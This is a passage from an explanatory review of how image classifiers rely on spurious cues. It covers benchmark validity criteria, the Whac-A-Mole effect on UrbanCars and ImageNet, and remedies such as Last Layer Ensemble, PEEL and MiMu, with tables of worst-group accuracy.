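### When benchmarks disagree about the best method

Bell and colleagues compared published results for 22 methods on several of these benchmarks. DFR, which retrains only the last layer of a network on balanced data, was best on Waterbirds and second-worst on NICO++. Across methods, scores on these two datasets were negatively correlated, and even scores on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated.

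"Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks" proposes three requirements for a valid benchmark. Standard training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), should do clearly worse on some groups than on others (ERM failure). Different methods should get different worst-group scores (discriminative power). The benchmark should also rank methods much as similar benchmarks do (convergent validity).

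To decide which benchmarks are similar, Bell and colleagues measure how much the spurious cue adds to the difficulty of the task. They train one network normally (ERM) and another (RW) with each picture weighted by the size of the training set divided by the size of its group. In Waterbirds, a waterbird on land gets a weight of about 86 and a landbird on land about 1.4. The measure is:

*K* = log( *P*(correct labels of the worst group | RW) ÷ *P*(correct labels of the worst group | ERM) )

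If the reweighted network gives a picture's correct label a probability of 0.8 and the ordinary network gives it 0.2, *K* for that picture is log 4, or about 1.4. A value near zero means penalising the cue makes little difference. When the researchers varied the data as a check, *K* rose as they strengthened the link between background and label, and fell as they covered the background with noise.

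Two other test cases are Citybirds, which replaces the scenes of Waterbirds with urban and rural ones, and a set of photographs taken in Asia or Europe, where the task is to tell animals from plants. A simple classifier could not identify the region in the second set, so the region is not a usable cue there.

| Dataset | *K* | Spread across groups, standard training | Spread across methods | Convergent validity |
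|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| Animals or plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |

The spreads are standard deviations in percentage points. Convergent validity measures how quickly a benchmark's agreement with the others falls as their *K* values differ more, so higher values are better.

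ImageNet-9 fails all three requirements, but the version tested has no background labels, so its groups are the nine classes and the result does not count against the background gap. The animals-or-plants set and MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, fail only on convergent validity. Passing the other two requirements proves little on its own, since groups can differ in difficulty for many reasons and even a set without a usable cue passes them. Part of Waterbirds' high score also comes from Citybirds, which has the same birds, group sizes and *K*.

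Even among the valid datasets, the best-performing method changes from one to another. In the researchers' runs, LISA, which trains on blended pairs of images, came first on Waterbirds by only 0.3 points, while reweighting came first on Citybirds, a near-copy of Waterbirds. Group DRO scored 84.8% on Waterbirds in these runs, 90.6% in the comparison by Jo and colleagues and 91.4% in the original paper, so its score varies more between papers than the leading methods' scores differ within one.

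#### The recipe for choosing a benchmark

Bell and colleagues advise developers to compute *K* for their data, find the valid benchmark with the closest *K*, and use the method that does best on that benchmark. They tested this procedure by treating each of eight datasets in turn as the new problem. It beat the usual choice, the method with the best average over all benchmarks, on six of the eight. It was the best of the three strategies they compared, or tied for best, on five.

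The gains were small. Averaged over the eight datasets, the recipe raised worst-group accuracy by about 0.35 points over the usual choice. A simpler strategy, averaging only over valid benchmarks, always selected resampling the groups to equal size and raised accuracy by about 0.8 points. The recipe did worst on MetaShift, where it lost 3.6 points. It also needs group labels to compute *K*, as the researchers acknowledge, so it cannot help with a cue nobody has identified.

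One of the eight datasets was Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from around the world. Image models do worse on its photographs from outside Western countries, but its *K* was low, which suggests that spurious cues are not the main reason for the gap. Bell and colleagues therefore question whether methods designed for benchmarks such as Waterbirds are appropriate for this problem.

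## Several shortcuts at once, and what happens when one is removed

Most designed datasets, including Waterbirds, contain one planted cue, but ordinary photographs often contain several. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* gives the example of a waterbird picture with both water behind the bird and a photographer's signature. The COVID-19 detectors that DeGrave and colleagues studied responded to both side markers and shoulder position.

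Li and colleagues, who found the watermarks on ImageNet's cartons, showed that when a method removes one of these cues, a network may make more errors on images where another is misleading. They named the effect after Whac-A-Mole, the fairground game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up.

### A worked example with three cues

Take the invented cows and camels from the first section, but make the animals small, so that the shape points to the right class only 75% of the time. The background is still right 95% of the time. As a third cue, a barn stands in 80% of the cow pictures and 20% of the camel pictures. Suppose that the three cues vary independently among pictures of the same animal. A linear classifier trained with the usual logistic loss then gives each cue this weight, where *p* is how often the cue is right:

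weight = log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))

The weights are 1.10 for the shape, 2.94 for the background and 1.39 for the barn. The classifier adds the weights of the cues that point to "cow", subtracts the weights of those that point to "camel", and answers "cow" if the total is positive.

Randomising a cue in every training picture removes it by bringing its weight to zero. The table gives the totals for cows whose shape favours the correct label, so a negative total means the model misclassifies the cow.

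| Cow picture | All cues | Background removed | Barn removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On grass, with barn | 5.43 | 2.48 | 4.04 | 1.10 |
| On sand, with barn | −0.46 | 2.48 | −1.85 | 1.10 |
| On grass, no barn | 2.66 | −0.29 | 4.04 | 1.10 |
| On sand, no barn | −3.23 | −0.29 | −1.85 | 1.10 |

Removing the background corrects the prediction for the cow on sand beside a barn but creates a new error for the cow on grass without a barn, because the grass no longer outweighs the barn's absence. The barn's weight is still 1.39, but its share of the total weight has risen from 26% to 56%.

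Removing one cue can also increase the absolute weight on another when the two overlap. With the usual penalty on large weights, a classifier divides the weight between two cues that always appear together, so removing one moves its share to the other.

### UrbanCars

Li and colleagues built UrbanCars to measure this effect with two cues of known strength. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as pickup trucks and vans. Each picture shows a car pasted at the centre of an urban scene, such as an alley, or a country scene, such as a forest road. To the right of the car is a smaller object, either an urban one, such as a fireplug or stop sign, or a farm animal.

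The background and the object each match the car's class in 95% of training pictures, independently of each other. The training set has 4,000 pictures per class. The last column shows a ResNet-50's accuracy after standard training, calculated from the published gaps.

| Background | Object | Share of training set | Training pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | Matches | 90.25% | 7,220 | about 99% |
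| Conflicts | Matches | 4.75% | 380 | 82.3% |
| Matches | Conflicts | 4.75% | 380 | 86.4% |
| Conflicts | Conflicts | 0.25% | 20 | 28.4% |

Worst-group accuracy would reflect only the last row, so Li and colleagues compute a gap for each cue. They first average the accuracies of all the groups, weighted by their shares of the training set. Each gap is then a difference from this average:

background gap = accuracy when only the background conflicts − average accuracy

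object gap = accuracy when only the object conflicts − average accuracy

combined gap = accuracy when both conflict − average accuracy

With standard training, average accuracy is 97.6% and the gaps are −15.3, −11.2 and −69.2 percentage points. When both cues are misleading, the network does much worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

### What remedies did on UrbanCars

The table shows some of the remedies that Li and colleagues tested, with results averaged over six runs. Gaps closer to zero are better. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one training picture into another and mixes their labels in proportion to area. CF+F augmentation greys out the car in some training pictures and replaces everything around it with noise in others. Balanced subsampling keeps equal numbers of pictures from every labelled group and discards the rest.

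| Remedy | Average accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| CutMix | 96.6% | −45.0 | −4.8 | −86.5 |
| CF+F augmentation | 96.8% | −16.0 | +0.4 | −19.4 |
| JTT, first network trained for one epoch | 95.9% | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 |
| JTT, first network trained for two epochs | 94.6% | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 |
| Group DRO, background labels | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
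| Group DRO, object labels | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labels | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Balanced subsampling, background labels | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Balanced subsampling, object labels | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Balanced subsampling, both labels | 71.1% | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

Methods given labels for one cue reduced the network's errors on that cue but increased its errors on the other. Subsampling with background labels shows the same pattern as the worked example. Accuracy fell from 86.4% to 56.2% when only the object conflicted and rose from 28.4% to 56.8% when both cues did. The two final accuracies are almost equal because the background had nearly stopped affecting the answer, so it could no longer correct for a misleading object. On a test with equal numbers of all four kinds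 of picture, accuracy would have risen only from about 74% to about 75%.

With labels for both cues, models could be trained to rely less on one cue without relying more on the other. But only ten pictures per class have both cues conflicting with the class, so balanced subsampling left just 80 training pictures, and its average accuracy fell to 71.1%.

JTT gives more weight to the pictures its first network got wrong, so its effect depends on which cue that network learned. After one epoch (one pass through the training set), a standard network's predictions matched the background's class for 82.6% of the validation pictures and the object's class for 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. Stopping the first network after one epoch therefore mostly reduced reliance on the background, and stopping it a little later mostly reduced reliance on the object. Li and colleagues also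 gave LfF two shortcut-finding networks instead of one, to see whether each would find a different cue, but both gaps were slightly larger than with standard training.

These comparisons favour the methods that train without cue labels, because the researchers still used a validation set labelled for both cues to decide when to stop training.

### Texture, background and watermark on ImageNet

ImageNet does not label the shortcut cues in its images, so Li and colleagues measured reliance on three of them with altered test sets, using ImageNet-W for the watermark, Stylized-ImageNet for texture and the ImageNet-9 background gap for background. They retrained only the last layer of a ResNet-50, each time adding one kind of altered image to the ordinary training set.

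| Added training pictures | Ordinary accuracy | Change with watermark, all classes | Change with watermark, cartons | Change on stylised pictures | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4% | −25.4 | +30 | −69.4 | −5.19 |
| Random watermarks | 76.3% | −5.8 | +14 | −69.3 | −5.34 |
| Stylised pictures | 75.9% | −25.9 | +36 | −64.0 | −5.66 |
| Random backgrounds | 76.0% | −25.0 | +36 | −68.4 | −4.67 |
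| All three, Last Layer Ensemble | 76.3% | −6.2 | +10 | −61.0 | −3.82 |

Each kind of altered picture reduced the effect of the cue it altered and increased the effect of at least one other. Li and colleagues found that style transfer keeps the outlines of the watermark's Chinese characters in the carton pictures and sometimes makes them stand out more. Background replacement leaves the watermark untouched because the mark lies over the carton itself.

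This explanation is plausible, but some of the changes in the table are tiny. The rise from +30 to +36 on cartons is three pictures out of 50, and the increase in the background gap from random watermarks is about six pictures out of 4,185. Training an entire ResNet-50 on stylised pictures alone had larger side effects, raising the carton gain and widening the background gap from −5.5 to −7.8. But that network was also much less accurate on ordinary pictures, so it may just have been a worse classifier.

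CutMix is a stronger case because it did harm on three datasets. It tripled the background gap on UrbanCars, widened the gap on ImageNet and lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 73.9% to 47.4%. Li and colleagues attribute this to its labels, which are mixed in proportion to image area and so teach the network to predict from a large background instead of a smaller object.

#### Large pretrained models

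Li and colleagues also report that many large pretrained models rely less on one cue but more on another. In the table, SWAG is a model pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures, and MAE is pretrained to fill in hidden patches of ImageNet pictures. The fourth column gives accuracy on the stylised pictures, calculated from the second and third columns.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Change on stylised pictures | Accuracy on stylised pictures | Change with watermark, cartons | Background gap |
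|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet labels | 81.1% | −62.6 | 18.5% | +26 | −5.4 |
| ViT-B/16, SWAG, new last layer only | 81.9% | −67.3 | 14.6% | +18 | −10.4 |
| ViT-B/16, SWAG, all layers trained further | 85.3% | −67.0 | 18.3% | +24 | −4.4 |
| ViT-B/16, MAE, all layers trained further | 83.7% | −65.2 | 18.5% | +24 | −4.5 |
| ViT-L/16, ImageNet labels | 79.7% | −61.4 | 18.2% | +34 | −6.5 |
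| ViT-L/16, SWAG, all layers trained further | 88.1% | −63.5 | 24.6% | +20 | −2.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI's collection | 76.6% | −61.3 | 15.3% | +12 | −3.7 |

The count of amplified cues is too high, because the gap between ordinary and altered pictures also widens when a model improves on ordinary ones. MAE's accuracy drops 2.6 points more on stylised pictures than the ordinary ViT-B/16's does, but the two models are equally accurate on those pictures. The large SWAG model counts as more reliant on texture even though its accuracy on stylised pictures is 6.4 points higher. The SWAG model with only a new last layer is a clearer case of amplification, because its background gap doubled while its accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly changed.

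CLIP did not do worse than the ordinary ViT-L/16 on any of the three cues, though it still relied on all of them.

### Last Layer Ensemble

One set of weights may struggle to learn from conflicting edits, for example when style transfer strengthens the watermark that another edit is meant to make useless. Li and colleagues' Last Layer Ensemble therefore trains several last layers on top of one shared network. One learns from unedited pictures, and each of the others learns from pictures with one kind of edit. The method uses three last layers for UrbanCars and four for ImageNet.

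A further small classifier learns to recognise which kind of edit, if any, a picture has had. For a new picture *x*, its probabilities decide how much each last layer counts:

score of class *k* = Σ over edits *d* of *P*(*d* | *x*) × score of class *k* from layer *d*

If a picture looks stylised, the layer trained on stylised pictures has the most influence. When the shared network is also being trained, as on UrbanCars, the edit classifier is kept from changing it, because otherwise the network would learn to represent the cues it should ignore.

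The method needs no cue labels for the training pictures, but a developer has to know which kinds of cue are present and how to edit each one. For UrbanCars, the researchers used outlines of the car and the object to swap backgrounds and objects between classes.

Last Layer Ensemble was the only method in the UrbanCars table that brought all three gaps within six points of zero while keeping average accuracy above 95%. Training only the last layers, with the shared network frozen, still left a combined gap of −43.3, so much of the improvement came from retraining the whole network. On ImageNet, the method reduced all the measured gaps for the ResNet-50. Averaging the last layers equally, without the edit classifier, raised the carton gain from 10 to 36 points, so choosing between layers matters.

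One weakness of the ImageNet result is that the training edits closely resemble the tests. On ImageNet-R, a collection of art, cartoons and other renditions that did not come from style transfer, the loss of accuracy fell only from 56.2 to 54.9 points. Adding only stylised pictures reduced it further, to 53.2 points. Li and colleagues also warn that their method may amplify cues that the developer doesn't know about.

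### When removing a cue should cause new errors

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, turned the reasoning of the cows example into a general rule. The model has two equally common classes, one core cue and any number of spurious cues, all independent of each other within a class. The classifier is linear, and training covers a cue by randomising it in every picture. For a test picture whose core cue is right, the margin is:

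*M* = core weight + weights of uncovered cues that agree with the label − weights of uncovered cues that conflict with it

The classifier is right when *M* is positive. Covering a cue that agrees with the label lowers *M* by that cue's weight, so it causes a new error exactly when

0 < *M* ≤ weight of the newly covered cue

The cow on grass without a barn meets this condition. Its margin is 2.66 and the background's weight is 2.94.

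Alavi also proved that covering more cues never lowers worst-group accuracy in this model. The worst group is the one where every uncovered cue conflicts, and its margin rises with each cue covered. The model classifies all groups correctly once the core weight exceeds the combined weights of the uncovered cues, so not every cue has to be covered. If the barn matched the label 70% of the time instead of 80%, its weight would be 0.85, and covering the background alone would be enough.

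#### Tests with real networks

Alavi added a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating to CIFAR-10 pictures of cats and dogs. Each cue matched the label 95% of the time. A ResNet-18 trained in the standard way to tell the two animals apart reached 99.2% accuracy on pictures like those in the training set and 0.0% in the worst group. Alavi then trained networks with every combination of the four cues covered. In 97.6% of the cases where covering one more cue significantly changed a group's accuracy, the change went in the predicted direction. Covering a helpful cue while another cue was still misleading the network lowered accuracy by 32.7 points on average. Covering all four raised worst-group accuracy to 70.9%.

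One prediction was that covering another cue would not affect accuracy on pictures whose misleading cues were all covered already, but accuracy fell by 8.5 points. Alavi attributes the drop to hard-to-recognise animals that the remaining cues had helped the network to label.

A second experiment used bird photographs with a background that matched the label 95% of the time and a watermark that matched it 90% of the time. Covering the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark did not match the label. Covering the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on pictures where only the background did not match. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background covered, 85.8% with the watermark covered, and 98.2% with both covered.

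The predicted declines depend on the assumption that every training picture is edited. When simulations edited only half the pictures, only 35% of those declines occurred, because covered cues kept some of their weight. Faulty edits can also lower accuracy. With only the background covered, Alavi replaced the bird with one of the other class in 5% of the edits without changing the label, and worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%.

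PEEL, the method built on this analysis, tests which edits change a network's scores, checks a sample of those edits for damage to the object, and retrains on the edits that remain. On a rebuilt UrbanCars, it reached 94.1% worst-group accuracy, against 20.0% for standard training, using exact swaps of the original image layers. A version that used edits made by image-generating software reached 72.0%, and on CelebA it did slightly worse than standard training.

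Alavi discloses using AI tools to draft the proofs and to design and run the experiments. The additive rule is simple enough to check by hand, and independent replication would be most useful for the experiments.

### Transformers with strong and weak cues

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MiMu*, studied a large ViT on ImageNet-9 images with added watermarks of varying size, font and position. They call the background a strong shortcut and the watermark a weak one, because a model trained with only the background as a cue did worst when the cues changed. A model trained with both cues usually performed between the two single-cue models. The watermark seems to have reduced the model's reliance on the background, so removing it could make the model rely more on the background again.

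Their remedy, MiMu, can be applied without knowing what the cues are. It trains a source model with an extra penalty for confident mistakes. A second model then learns to match the source model's softened predictions and its attention to the image patches. Random masking hides some positions during this step so that the second model cannot depend on one fixed region. Masking about 10% of the patches worked best.

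| Test pictures | Standard training | JTT | MiMu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual background and watermark | 98.0% | 98.1% | 97.8% |
| Background from a random class | 77.1% | 77.3% | 80.2% |
| Watermark from another class | 73.6% | 74.2% | 80.4% |
| Both | 74.2% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

MiMu improved on both cues at once, but its score still dropped by about 18 points or more in every altered test. The standard model did no worse with both cues changed than with only the watermark changed, which the additive rule would not predict. The altered tests may differ in more than the named cue.

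### Remedies tested on a single cue

A good score on Waterbirds shows that a method reduced reliance on the background, but not whether it increased errors from other cues. Results on UrbanCars suggest that such increases can be large when a developer knows only one of the cues. The risk also depends on the method. With labels for only the co-occurring object, balanced subsampling of the whole training set widened the background gap from −15.4 to −60.2 points. DFR, which applies the same balancing only to the last layer, widened it to −19.1, but it also reduced reliance on the object less.

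Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the pictures the classifier will be used on. Subsampling with background labels helps if backgrounds often mislead and objects seldom do, and hurts if the reverse is true. Reporting accuracy for every combination of cues would show both effects, but the number of combinations doubles with each two-valued cue, so eight cues give 256.

Shortcuts are also harder to detect when there are several. When Alavi added eight redundant cues to the cat and dog pictures, randomising one rarely changed the answer, because the other seven outweighed it. Counting changed answers detected no cues in three of five runs, while measuring changes in the network's score detected all eight. So if editing a cue leaves a classifier's answers unchanged, that is weak evidence that the classifier ignores the cue.
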